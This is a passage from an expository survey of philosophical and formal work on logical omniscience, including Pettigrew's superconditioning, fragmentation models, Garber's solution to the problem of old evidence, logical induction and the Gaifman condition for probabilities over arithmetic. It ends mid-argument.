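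The student has credence 0.6 in Peirce's law before filling in its truth table. The formula is true in every logically possible world, so by the standard argument a credence of 1 would be better. But the student hasn't yet ruled out worlds where the formula is false in some row. In those worlds a credence of 1 gets a penalty of 1, while 0.6 gets 0.36, so neither credence is better in every world the student still considers possible.

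### Filling in the table

Let L be the claim that Peirce's law is true in all four rows, and suppose the student has credence 0.6 in L but no credences about single rows. Conditionalization, the usual Bayesian rule for learning, divides the credence in "L and the evidence" by the credence in the evidence. The student can't conditionalize on "row 1 is true" because they have no credence in it to divide by.

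Pettigrew's rule for such cases is superconditioning. A plan for updating satisfies it if some set of weights yields both the old credences and all the planned new ones. If E is the set of worlds that would remain after the person learns something, the new credence must be

c_E(X) = [Σ λ_w · v_w(X)] / [Σ λ_w], with both sums over the worlds in E.

The same weights, summed over all the worlds, must give the old credence. For the student, we can put weight 0.6 on the world where all four rows are true and 0.1 on each of four worlds where exactly one row is false. Each row that comes out true then eliminates one of those four worlds.

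| Rows found true | Total weight remaining | Credence in L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.00 |

Now suppose the student plans to lower this credence to 0.5 if row 1 comes out true. A bookmaker can sell the student a $1 bet on L for 60 cents. If row 1 is false, the bet is worthless and the student loses 60 cents. If row 1 is true, the bookmaker buys the bet back for 50 cents and the student loses 10 cents. The student loses either way, and no weights fit this plan.

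A true row can't lower the student's credence in L, but superconditioning leaves open how much it should raise that credence. With other weights, the credence after row 1 could be anything from 0.6 to 1. A student who put all of the remaining 0.4 on worlds where row 1 is false would become certain of L after checking only that row.

### When not thinking is irrational

Pettigrew answers the complaint about laziness with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Judged by a person's current credences, free information never lowers the expected value of a later choice, and it raises that value if it might change the choice for the better. This is because someone who learns more can still choose whatever they would have chosen before. Hacking's calculation for the man comparing two products is a special case. Pettigrew concludes that people are irrational if they skip reasoning when they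 expect to gain more from it than they would lose by doing it.

Suppose the student gets $1 for correctly saying whether Peirce's law is a tautology. An immediate answer is worth 60 cents, and an answer after completing the table is worth the full dollar. So skipping the table is irrational if filling it in takes less than 40 cents' worth of effort.

The gain from checking only row 1 and then answering is harder to determine. The check helps only if the row is false, because the student then switches to the right answer. The expected gain in dollars is therefore the weight on worlds where row 1 is false, which could be anything from 0 to 0.4. Pettigrew requires reasoning only if it is worth its cost under every set of weights that fits the person's credences. So the student may refuse to check a single row, however cheap, but not to complete the whole table if that is cheap.

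Pettigrew proves a similar theorem about accuracy, which applies even when there is no prize. The student's expected penalty at a credence of 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and completing the table would reduce it to 0. But the student has to decide what accuracy is worth before weighing this reduction against the effort.

This test makes rationality depend on the person. Pettigrew has taught classical logic for years, so he could confirm one of de Morgan's laws with almost no effort and would be irrational to doubt it, but a first-year student might doubt it without being irrational. Pettigrew also doesn't have to draw a line between obvious and subtle logical truths, a task Eells had left to others.

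However, the test relies on the person's own credences. If the student had a credence of 0.99 in L for no reason, the table would seem to be worth only one cent. Eells's objection about baseless confidence therefore applies to Pettigrew as much as to Hacking.

### Omniscience as an ideal

The same test gives a different result for an agent that can think without using time or other resources. It would have to learn every logical fact that might change its credences, though making observations might still use resources. Pettigrew concludes that such ideal agents must be logically omniscient but need not know every fact about the world. No computer, however fast, could be such an agent for arithmetic, since no program can compute coherent credences for all arithmetical sentences.

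*Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (Smithies 2015) defends the stronger view that rationality itself requires logical omniscience. Smithies argues that logical facts give everyone justification for believing them, whatever reasoning a person has done, and that an ideally rational person believes everything they have justification to believe. His view implies, as Pettigrew's does not, that the student with the unfinished truth table falls short of ideal rationality, though we may call the student reasonable by ordinary standards.

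Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, discusses an example from David Christensen that Smithies also uses. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. Cherry is also confident that anyone near a cub is in danger, but has no idea that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly is irrational. Christensen and Smithies take this to show that logical lapses, unlike ignorance of facts, are failures of rationality. Someone with no such lapses would be logically omniscient.

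Dogramaci replies, following Gilbert Harman, that we have to draw a conclusion only if we are interested in it or ought to be. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. But she has no duty to clutter her mind with conclusions like "birds fly or the moon is cheese", and may have no interest in Fermat's last theorem. Even if logic supports believing every logical truth, Dogramaci thinks this permits us to believe them but doesn't oblige us to.

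Christensen also compares ideal rationality with ideal chess, which no human plays. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to make some move, while a believer doesn't have to form an opinion. This answer works well for theorems that nobody has asked about, but less well for someone who has to name a price for a bet on a digit of pi. Even if the bettor accepts that the ideal credence is either 0 or 1, they don't know which, so the ideal doesn't help them.

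### Is anything still irrational?

Dogramaci charges that a theory Robbie Williams published in 2018 makes any credences acceptable, because it counts impossible worlds. Williams wanted to allow for people who are unsure which logic is correct. For example, the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") leads some philosophers to doubt that every sentence of the form "P or not-P" is true. He therefore replaced the logically possible worlds with the worlds that might be actual according to the person.

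Dogramaci thinks nobody could violate the resulting norms. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 in rain, 1/2 in snow and 3/4 in "rain or snow", and seems to believe it can't both rain and snow. We can always reinterpret them as giving credence 1/4 to worlds where it does both. Likewise, a student who understands a proof and is certain of its premises can doubt the conclusion without violating the norms, as long as they say it might be false.

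Dogramaci reports a reply that Williams suggested. Accepting a logic excludes some worlds, even if the person who accepts it says that those worlds might be actual. But then anyone who accepts classical logic must again see every remote consequence of what they are certain of. Williams acknowledges this and doesn't claim to have solved the problem for remote truths.

Pettigrew defends his own norm by arguing that, although there may be no sentence that everybody has to be certain of, each person has to be certain of whatever their own thinking has established. For example, he has often derived "(p → q) → (not-q → not-p)" for his classes, so he would be irrational if his credence in it were 0.5. This defense answers the charge only if the facts about which worlds he has ruled out are independent of his credences. Pettigrew believes that they are, but he leaves open how thinking rules worlds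 out.

He also says that a sentence can't be true in all of a person's remaining worlds without the person realising it, because the person's own thinking eliminated the other worlds. This doesn't seem to follow. Suppose that on Monday a student rules out every world where p is false, and on Tuesday every world where p is true and q is false. Then q is true in all the remaining worlds, so the norm requires the student to be certain of q, but the student may never have put the two results together.

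Pettigrew could say that on Tuesday the student learned only that the sentence "if p then q" is true, and hasn't ruled out impossible worlds where that sentence and p are true but q is false. But a student who understood conditionals in general would rule out all such worlds at once. Their credences would then have to respect everything that follows by modus ponens, however many steps that takes.

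### How small steps add up

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that this difficulty affects any theory with a single set of credences. Suppose a person's credence never drops from one sentence to another that obviously follows from it. If A_1, A_2, …, A_k are the steps of a long argument, each an obvious consequence of the one before, then

c(A_1) ≤ c(A_2) ≤ … ≤ c(A_k),

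and so c(A_1) ≤ c(A_k). The calculation of a remote digit of pi is a chain like this, so no norm can make a single set of credences respect all the obvious inferences without also making it respect remote ones.

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, respond by allowing an agent's credences at any given moment to violate even obvious inferences. In their model, any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences describes an impossible world. Each agent has a list of inference rules and can take at most n steps of inference. Reasoning extends each impossible world with sentences that follow from those already in it. They prove that if B follows from A in at most n steps, and the agent has credence x in A, some course of n-step reasoning would bring the agent's credence in B to at least x.

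For example, suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in "(A and B) and C" but only 0.2 in A. Reaching A takes two steps, each of which splits up an "and". An agent who can take two steps can raise the credence in A to at least 0.7. An agent who can take only one step can do this for "A and B", but may not be able to for A. The ability to make obvious inferences no longer implies omniscience, because each inference uses up a step.

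Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that this is an account of what agents can infer, not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if "ought" implies "can", the account at least limits what we can demand of people. They don't want to require every inference within reach, since most would only fill the mind with useless beliefs. So an agent who keeps the credences 0.7 and 0.2 forever violates no norm. Pettigrew considers the two theories complementary, and his comparison of drawbacks and benefits could determine when the steps are worth taking.

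Counting steps can also overstate what an agent can do, because in this model an agent can reach a conclusion if some short enough series of steps leads to it, whether or not the agent could find that series. For example, checking the two 500-digit prime factors of a thousand-digit number takes about 250,000 single-digit multiplications, so an agent with n in the millions would count as able to become certain of the factors, however hard they are to find.

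Elga and Rayo keep credences coherent but give each person several sets of them. In their example, two people are doing a crossword and both know how to spell "dreamt". One of them can't think of a six-letter word ending in "mt", though they would say yes at once if asked whether "dreamt" is such a word. Elga and Rayo represent this person with a table that gives a coherent probability function for each type of situation. The person should choose the option with the highest expected value according to the function for the situation they are in. In each situation, a logically competent person has to respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", but only for the sentences they are attending to.

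In their main example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means "it is sunny" and W means "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

At first Watson thinks the sentence might well be true. He then sees that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is, and that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. The remaining part rules out S and W together, so the whole sentence is a contradiction. Each time he notices one of these facts, he conditionalizes all of his probability functions on it. By the end they all give the sentence probability 0, and he declines the bet.

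Elga and Rayo treat what to think about next as a choice like any other, which is rational if it has the highest expected value. Watson doesn't have to calculate these values himself, because Elga and Rayo use them only to judge his choice from outside. This partly avoids the regress in Hacking's example, where the man needed a calculation to decide whether to calculate.

Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo an example in which their model is still too demanding. A poker player is about to be dealt a card and is attending only to "it is an ace" and "it is a heart". The player has credence 4/52 in the first, 13/52 in the second, and 1/52 in both together. The model requires a credence of exactly 16/52 in "an ace or a heart", but we wouldn't usually call someone irrational for not having done this sum. Elga and Rayo accept the point and describe their model as simplified.

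Schwarz (2026) finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds but still too crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, yet fail with seven or eight, and existing models don't explain why. In Elga and Rayo's version, Watson has a perfect memory, so he can combine any number of facts once he has attended to each. Elga and Rayo build on an older strategy of Robert Stalnaker's, which combines fragmentation with the idea that mathematical ignorance is really ignorance about language. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that this combination fails.

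### Judging the reasoning

Suppose two people both have a credence of 1/10 that the trillionth digit of pi is a 2. One has considered that there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them, while the other just likes the number 1/10. Their credences are equally coherent, but Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, argues that a credence is rational only if the reasoning behind it followed correct rules, so the second person's credence is irrational.

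One of his rules allows anyone who grasps a proof of a claim to become certain of it on that basis. In the case of pi, a quick and fallible rule first gives a credence of 1/10, which the slower rule about proofs can later overturn. His rules are permissions, but they become obligations when the person is, or ought to be, interested in the claim.

Other rules concern claims that exclude each other. The person from the discussion of Hacking has credence 0.3 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.8 in "A or B", and knows that A and B exclude each other. One rule allows them to lower their credence in "A or B" to 0.6, and another allows them to raise their credences in A and B until they add up to 0.8. Dogramaci admits he has no general way to choose between these rules. He compares the choice to deciding whether to accept the conclusion of a valid argument or reject a premise.

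This approach can explain what is wrong with a baseless credence of 0.98, which the other theories permit. But Dogramaci concentrates on infallible rules, like the one about proofs, and leaves to others the fallible rule that yields 1/10, which someone needs if they have to bet before there is a proof.

### A single update and an endless sequence

Logical induction also uses a set of worlds that shrinks as more becomes known, but its plausible worlds respect propositional logic from the first day, so Peirce's law is true in all of them. A logical inductor could still price the law at 60 cents for a thousand days. Pettigrew's student can doubt the law until the truth table is complete, but must then be certain of it immediately.

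Superconditioning also makes today's credence exactly match the expected later one. In the student's case, there is a 0.9 chance of moving to 2/3 and a 0.1 chance of moving to 0, so the expected later credence is 0.6. For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar match only in the limit. On any particular day, a logical inductor could lower its price for L after a row came out true, as in the plan that lost the student money.

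Over a long series of questions, however, Pettigrew's norms are weaker than the logical induction criterion. A person might treat each new input to the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 as an independent toss of a fair coin, with credence 1/2 that the program will output one of these numbers. After a million successes, their credence about the next input would still be 1/2. This violates neither Personal Probabilism nor superconditioning, because these norms allow the weights that make the cases independent. A logical inductor has to learn the pattern eventually.

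## Garber: learning that a theory implies known evidence

Ignorance of logic can affect credences in physics as well as in mathematics, because a scientist may not know what a new theory implies. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that standard Bayesian theory seems to rule out a common scientific argument, in which a long-known fact supports a new theory. In 1983 Daniel Garber replied that the difficulty comes from assuming logical omniscience.

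### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, shifts slightly with each revolution. By 1915, astronomers had known for more than half a century that it shifts faster than Newton's theory predicts. That year Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravitation, accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory.

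In Bayesian theory, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H given E) is greater than P(H). But scientists were already certain of the shift, so P(E) = 1. It follows that P(H and E) = P(H), and therefore

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H).

So the shift can't confirm general relativity or any other theory. This is the problem of old evidence.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, distinguishes why the shift is still good evidence today from how it raised Einstein's confidence in 1915. He suggests that it is good evidence today because learning about it would have raised our credence in the theory if we hadn't already known. But it is hard to say what our credences would then have been. Eells notes that if knowing E once saved someone's life, they would have no credences at all had they not known it. Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem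 of old evidence*, adds that astronomers could have missed the shift only if their science had developed very differently, and we can't tell what such astronomers would have made of Einstein's theory. Eells prefers to use actual history, and counts E as evidence for H if learning E once raised the person's credence in H. However, Einstein knew about the shift before he had the theory.

Einstein's confidence in general relativity rose in 1915, and Garber attributes the rise to Einstein's learning that the theory implied the known shift in Mercury's perihelion. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as he thought of the theory, and his initial credence would have reflected it. An ordinary physicist who designs a theory to yield a known result also knows the implication from the start, and Garber accepts that the result then gives the theory no further support.

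Good's approach doesn't help here. Under it, someone who learns that H implies E sets P(E given H) to 1 and then repairs any incoherence, which could raise P(H), lower it or leave it unchanged. If E is already certain, P(E given H) is already 1, so the discovery changes nothing.

### Implication as an atomic sentence

Garber wants people to learn implications by conditionalizing, just as they learn other facts. To do this, they must have a credence below 1 in a true implication before they learn it.

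Garber starts with a language whose simple sentences combine by "and", "or" and "not". For any two sentences A and B of this language, he adds a new sentence, A ⊢ B, which means "A implies B". The new sentence is atomic, so the probability axioms treat it as a single unit. A world is any assignment of truth values to the atomic sentences, old and new. Coherence still requires certainty about every truth-functional tautology, but it places no limits on the credence in an atomic sentence.

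Garber compares this system to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem. To make ⊢ behave more like implication, he adds a condition based on modus ponens:

P(A and B and (A ⊢ B)) = P(A and (A ⊢ B)).

A person must therefore give no credence to worlds where A is true and implies B, but B is false.

Garber proves that this condition doesn't bring back logical omniscience. He constructs a coherent function that satisfies it and gives every sentence A ⊢ B a value strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology and B a contradiction. He starts from a function on the original language that gives 0 only to contradictions. If A is neither a tautology nor a contradiction, he gives A ⊢ B the same credences as not-A, both alone and in combination with other sentences. The credence of not-A is strictly between 0 and 1, and the condition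 holds because both sides contain "A and not-A" and so equal 0. If A is a tautology and B isn't, A ⊢ B takes the credences of B, so both sides equal P(B). In the remaining cases, A ⊢ B can take the credences of any simple sentence.

The construction also shows how weak the condition is. Under this function, A ⊢ B behaves just like "A is false", so learning that a theory implies a known fact would reduce the credence in the theory to 0.

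### A numerical case

Garber therefore needs a further theorem for old evidence, where E is already certain. He proves that, apart from some trivial cases, for any values of P(H) and P(H ⊢ E) strictly between 0 and 1, infinitely many coherent probability functions have those values, satisfy his condition and make P(H given H ⊢ E) greater than P(H).

In his example, both values are 0.4. The "rises" column below gives his numbers, and the other columns show different results from the same method.

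| | Credence rises | Stays the same | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, H ⊢ E true | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| H true, H ⊢ E false | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| H false, H ⊢ E true | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| H false, H ⊢ E false | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Credence in H after learning H ⊢ E | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

In Garber's case, the new credence is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Old evidence can therefore support a new theory when someone discovers that the theory implies it. But the other two columns are just as coherent. The credence in H rises only if the person thinks H is more likely to imply E when H is true than when H is false. Garber admits that he found no illuminating way to say when this condition should hold.

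### What the new sentences leave out

Van Fraassen objects that Garber has hardly shown that his new sentences are about implication, since "A and B" also satisfies modus ponens. Garber lists several properties of implication that don't follow from his condition. For example, the condition allows someone to be certain that A implies B and that B implies C, yet have credence 0.1 that A implies C. Garber could add rules to prevent this, but each one would bring the theory closer to logical omniscience.

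Van Fraassen tries adding conditional proof, the rule that if B can be derived from the assumption A, then A implies B. For credences, the rule makes A ⊢ B certain if B is certain given A under every credence function in some class. Suppose the class contains the functions a person could reach by learning more. Once E is certain, it stays certain in all of them, so H ⊢ E is certain for every theory H, and the person can't discover that a particular theory implies E. To avoid this, the class has to include credences the person might have had without knowing E. This again requires the imaginary history in which nobody had noticed Mercury's shift.

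Eells objects that Garber asks both too much and too little of a reasoner. A person must be certain of every tautology in the language, however complicated, but may doubt "for every x, if x is F then x is F" if it enters the language as an atomic sentence. A physicist might have to be certain of a long tautology "if A then B" but be free to doubt H ⊢ E, even if H and E have the same internal structure as A and B.

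Like Hacking's axioms, Garber's rules permit baseless credences. They allow someone who is certain of the axioms needed to calculate the 10^100th digit of pi to have credence 0.98 that these axioms imply the digit is a 7, just as they allow credence 1/10.

### When should the credence rise?

Ilkka Niiniluoto made a proposal similar to Garber's in 1983, in less formal detail. In the same year Richard Jeffrey tried to say when learning an implication must raise the credence in a theory. Let X be "H implies E" and Y be "H implies not-E". Jeffrey's crucial assumption is that

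P(H given X or Y) ≥ P(H),

so learning that the theory makes some definite prediction about the matter doesn't count against it. Since E is certain, H must be false if Y is true. The credence in H given "X or Y" is therefore an average of the credence given X and 0, which means the credence given X must be higher than this average, and so higher than P(H).

Eells shows that this assumption excludes many ordinary cases. If X and Y are equally likely, the credence given X is twice the average, so it must be at least 2 × P(H). A physicist who starts with credence 0.6 in the theory would need to end with at least 1.2, which is impossible. Jeffrey supports the assumption with the example of Newton, who was encouraged to find that his theory of gravitation would have consequences for the tides, before he knew whether they were correct. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old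 Evidence*, replies that definite predictions make a theory worth pursuing, but not more likely to be true, since they give it more ways to be wrong.

John Earman considered replacing Jeffrey's assumption with certainty that either H implies E or H implies not-E. He recognised that scientists often lack this certainty. Einstein's 1915 paper on Mercury, for example, was incomplete because he hadn't proved that his solution to the equations was the only one. Earman also suggested that H is more credible if it implies E than if it implies neither E nor not-E, but Sprenger thinks this comes close to assuming the conclusion.

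In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced implication with explanation. They let X be "H adequately explains E" and Y be "H's best competitor adequately explains E". Their four conditions, as presented in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann 2019), require roughly that H be at least as credible when X is true as when X is false, whether or not Y is true in each case. It follows by averaging that learning X raises the credence in H. The conditions are plausible, but they already contain most of the result.

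They also permit some odd credences. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.9 in H if both H and its competitor explain E, 0.5 if only H does, 0.4 if neither does and 0.1 if only the competitor does. If the physicist has credence 0.7 that both explain E and 0.1 in each of the other cases, P(H) is 0.73. Learning that only H explains E would then reduce it to 0.5, though of the four cases this one ought to favor H the most. Eva and Hartmann conclude that the account is incomplete. They propose that old evidence confirms a theory when we become more confident that the theory is the only way to account for that evidence.

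Sprenger instead combines Garber's new sentences with credences from which certainty about E has been removed. If H is true and implies E, then E is certain. If H is false, whether H implies E makes no difference to the credence in E. Suppose that H and the claim that H implies E are independent and each have credence 0.4. Suppose also that E has credence 0.2 if H is true but doesn't imply E, and 0.1 if H is false. By Bayes' theorem, conditioning on E raises the credence in H to 0.78, and then learning that H implies E raises it to 0.87. But the calculation again depends on credences that nobody held in 1915. Kinney (2019), *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues that Sprenger's solution and that of Hartmann and Fitelson are each either unsound or poorly motivated.

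Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach. Whether H implies E is a matter of arithmetic once the sentences are coded as numbers, and he finds it bizarre that arithmetic should confirm a theory of gravity. He agrees with physicists that Mercury's orbit itself confirmed general relativity. He asks how probable each theory makes the observation, regardless of what anyone knows. The observed excess in Mercury's precession was 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5. General relativity predicts 43, while Newton's theory makes such a large excess extremely improbable. If the observation is a million times more probable under general relativity, even prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against general relativity become 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

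This is a good account of why the orbit is strong evidence. However, someone has to derive the 43 seconds before using it in the calculation, and Howson accepts that the derivation raised Einstein's confidence. Garber asked how a theory of credence should describe that step.

### Old evidence in a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues list the use of old evidence as desideratum 17, but say that logical inductors achieve it only in "a weak sense", by getting better at finding patterns in data they have already seen. In their view, a strong solution would explain how to invent theories like Einstein's, whereas a logical inductor just tries every efficient method of detecting patterns. Garber's problem is different because it begins when the scientist already has the theory.

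We can also ask Garber's question about a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the deductive process could list observations as well as theorems. Once E is on the list, the sentence "if H then E" is true in every plausible world, so it can't represent the discovery that H implies E. Instead, let X be the arithmetical sentence "there is a derivation of E from H with at most a million lines". X may be false even though E is true, and a finite search can settle it. Unlike Garber's atomic sentences, X has an internal structure that traders can use. Over a long series of such sentences, they can make the market's prices conform to facts about how derivations combine.

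Suppose the prices match Garber's case, with H and X at 40 cents each and "H and X" at 30 cents. A trader sells one share of "H and X" and buys three-quarters of a share of X, at no net cost. If the search finds no derivation, both are worthless and the trader breaks even. If it finds one, the trader's X holding is worth 75 cents, and "H and X" is now worth the same as H in every plausible world. If H still costs 40 cents, the trader can buy a share to cover the one it sold and keep 35 cents. Before the search ends, the trader risks at most 25 cents. If this happened with one theory after another forever, the trader would exploit the market. A logical inductor's prices therefore can't forever fail to reflect the support that its earlier prices implied.

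But this argument takes the 30-cent price as given. If "H and X" had cost 6 cents, as in the last column of the table, the same reasoning would require the price of H to fall to about 15 cents when the derivation appeared. Logical induction gives a reason to make Garber's kind of update over a long series of cases, but neither it nor Garber's account determines whether a given discovery should raise the theory's probability. For a single theory such as general relativity, logical induction requires no update on the day of the discovery.

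Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm doesn't reward new traders for old data either. A trader that joins the firm on day 1,000 gets a weight that depends only on its place on the list and its budget, even if its method would have predicted everything observed in the first 999 days. Old data can still affect prices if a trader tests theories against past observations and bets on those that fit.

Such a trader could profit from a theory's later predictions. For example, general relativity also predicted how much the sun bends starlight, which astronomers could check. If theories that explain old anomalies usually make correct new predictions, a logical inductor can learn to assign those predictions high probabilities before anyone tests them. Learning what probabilities to assign the theories themselves is harder. Observations never prove a universal law, so a trader who buys shares in a true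 one may never be certain of a profit.

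## Gaifman: probabilities for sentences of arithmetic

A universal law covers more cases than anyone can check, in arithmetic as well as in physics. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap began the project of assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, but his language could not express "every" or "some", according to *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982). *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman, 1964) extended the project to full first-order languages, with a rule that ties the probability of a universal claim to the probabilities of its instances. No computable method can both follow this rule for arithmetic and be coherent, even in the limit, and logical induction gives up the rule.

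Garrabrant and colleagues trace the approach back further, to a 1955 paper by the Polish logician Jerzy Łoś. Gaifman and Snir instead describe Łoś's version as a later variant of Gaifman's, but they may be referring to a different paper.

### Random models

A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are a model of Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic also has nonstandard models, which contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra "numbers" larger than all of these. Every sentence is either true or false in a given model, and by an earlier theorem of Gödel's, the axioms prove exactly the sentences true in all their models. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove is therefore true in some models and false in others.

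Yuan credits Gaifman with the theorem that connects models to coherence. Suppose P assigns probability 1 to every axiom of a theory. Then P is coherent exactly when there is a way to choose a model of the theory at random so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in the chosen model.

Coherent probabilities describe a random choice of a consistent theory, made by going through all the sentences in order and choosing whether each is true or false. If the first sentence has probability 0.6, it is chosen as true with probability 0.6 and false with probability 0.4. If the first two sentences are both true with probability 0.2, the remaining 0.4 of the first sentence's 0.6 goes to the case where the first is true and the second is false. Coherence ensures that the probabilities of the two branches at each step add up to the probability of the branch they split from. An infinite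 sequence of these choices settles every sentence. Any branch whose sentences contradict each other or the axioms has probability 0, so the result is a consistent theory with probability 1, and every consistent theory has a model.

Choosing a model of Peano arithmetic at random leaves no uncertainty about the digits of pi, because the 10^100th digit is the same in every model. As Yuan notes, the remaining uncertainty is about which model is the true whole numbers. In logical induction, by contrast, the digit can differ between plausible worlds.

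### The Gaifman condition

Gaifman's rule, now known as the Gaifman condition, is

P(for every n, F(n)) = lim P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)).

For example, let H(n) mean "toss n of this coin lands heads", and suppose someone gives probability 0.5 that the coin has two heads and 0.5 that it is fair. The first n tosses all land heads with probability 0.5 + 0.5/2^n, which approaches 0.5 as n grows. The Gaifman condition therefore requires a probability of 0.5 that every toss lands heads. After ten heads in a row, that probability rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/1,024), or about 99.9%, and it approaches 1 if the heads continue.

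Coherence alone would also allow a probability of 0.3 that every toss lands heads. The missing 0.2 would go to models where every toss with an ordinary number lands heads but some toss with a nonstandard number lands tails. However many heads this person saw, their credence in the universal claim would never rise above 0.3/0.5 = 60%. To exclude such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues include Gaifman's idea as desideratum 13 in their list: a reasoner's credence in a true universal claim should approach 1 as the reasoner sees more and more of its instances.

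Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named the condition in 1966. They also extended Gaifman's work to an infinitary language, where "H(0) and H(1) and H(2) and …" can be a single sentence. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, credits Gaifman, Scott and Krauss with a model theory for probability, in which consistency and consequence have definitions analogous to those in deductive logic.

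The Gaifman condition is a separate assumption, though it looks obvious if every object has a name, as every ordinary number does. Suppose someone is certain that some toss lands heads, and also certain, for each n, that toss n lands tails. Any finite number of these claims are true together in some sequence of tosses, so axioms about finitely many sentences can't rule out the combination, but the Gaifman condition does. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, argue that the condition follows from the other axioms if all the models contain just the named objects. But they rely on a lemma that Gaifman and Snir prove only for functions that already satisfy the condition.

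### Fixed arithmetic and uncertain facts

Gaifman and Snir combined the language of arithmetic with empirical predicates such as H. In all their worlds, the numbers are the ordinary whole numbers, and only the empirical facts vary. The combined language can express detailed hypotheses, such as "toss n lands heads exactly when n is prime". Under the Gaifman condition, the probabilities of all finite sequences of heads and tails determine the probability of every other sentence.

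Gaifman and Snir proved that as a person observes more and more tosses, their credence in each hypothesis tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. This happens with probability 1 according to the person's own initial credences, so Gaifman and Snir call the result an "inner" answer to the question of whether evidence leads to the truth.

Two people also come to agree if they initially give probability 0 to the same hypotheses (the exact condition is slightly stronger). Suppose one person starts with credence 0.5 that a coin is two-headed and another with 0.01, and both otherwise think the coin is fair. After twenty heads, their credences are about 99.9999% and 99.99%. A third person who started at 0 would still be at 0. Gaifman and Snir call this kind of zero credence dogmatism, and they prove that a less dogmatic probability function has to be harder to define.

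A simple case shows why. Suppose a program can compute the prior probability of every finite run of tosses, and these probabilities are all positive. We can then write a second program that generates a sequence of tosses by always choosing an outcome to which the prior gives at most a 60% chance, given the tosses so far. The prior probability of its first 100 tosses is at most 0.6^100, which is less than one in 10^22, and the probability keeps falling towards 0 as the sequence gets longer. By the Gaifman condition, the hypothesis that the coin follows this program has probability 0, so the person could never learn it, even though the pattern is computable. Dawid's contrary weather is built in much the same way. According to Mercier and colleagues, Gaifman credited the philosopher Hilary Putnam with first noticing this conflict between a rich language and probabilities that people can use.

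### No formula defines a Gaifman–Snir function

Arithmetic is the same in all of Gaifman and Snir's worlds, so every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. Mercier and colleagues show that the Gaifman condition leads to the same result even if we start with all models of Peano arithmetic, including nonstandard ones.

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, a calculation proves each instance, so any finite number of instances together have probability 1, and the Gaifman condition gives the conjecture probability 1 too. If it is false, a calculation refutes it, so it has probability 0. The same reasoning extends to the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every m there is a pair of twin primes above m. If there is a pair above a given m, a calculation proves it, so that instance has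 probability 1. If there isn't, "no pair lies above m" is true and is a universal claim like Goldbach's, so it has probability 1 and the instance has probability 0. Every instance therefore has the right probability, so the Gaifman condition gives the conjecture the right probability too. Repeating this argument for sentences with more and more quantifiers gives every true sentence probability 1.

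This makes the function extremely hard to describe. A function is arithmetically definable if some formula of arithmetic specifies its values to any chosen accuracy. Every computable function is definable, and so are many uncomputable ones, such as the function that assigns 1 to each program that eventually halts and 0 to every other program. But the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences. If a formula True(x) did, Gödel's construction would produce a sentence λ equivalent to "True does not hold of λ". True would then hold of λ exactly when λ was false, which is a contradiction.

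If a formula defined a Gaifman–Snir function P, then "P(φ) = 1" would pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So no such function is arithmetically definable, let alone computable. Gaifman and Snir knew this, and call a function definable if a formula specifies its values for finite combinations of empirical facts, such as runs of tosses. Mercier and colleagues object that this definition excludes the sentences of arithmetic, which were the reason for using a rich language.

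### No program computes a coherent function

If we drop the Gaifman condition, we still require ordinary coherence and probability 1 for each axiom of Peano arithmetic. A program that computed such probabilities could write out a complete, consistent theory containing Peano arithmetic. The opening section outlined the argument for this, and Mercier and colleagues give a version of it.

Suppose a program can compute P(φ) to any accuracy for every sentence φ. Go through the sentences in order, and let L be the conjunction of those we have accepted so far. For the next sentence φ,

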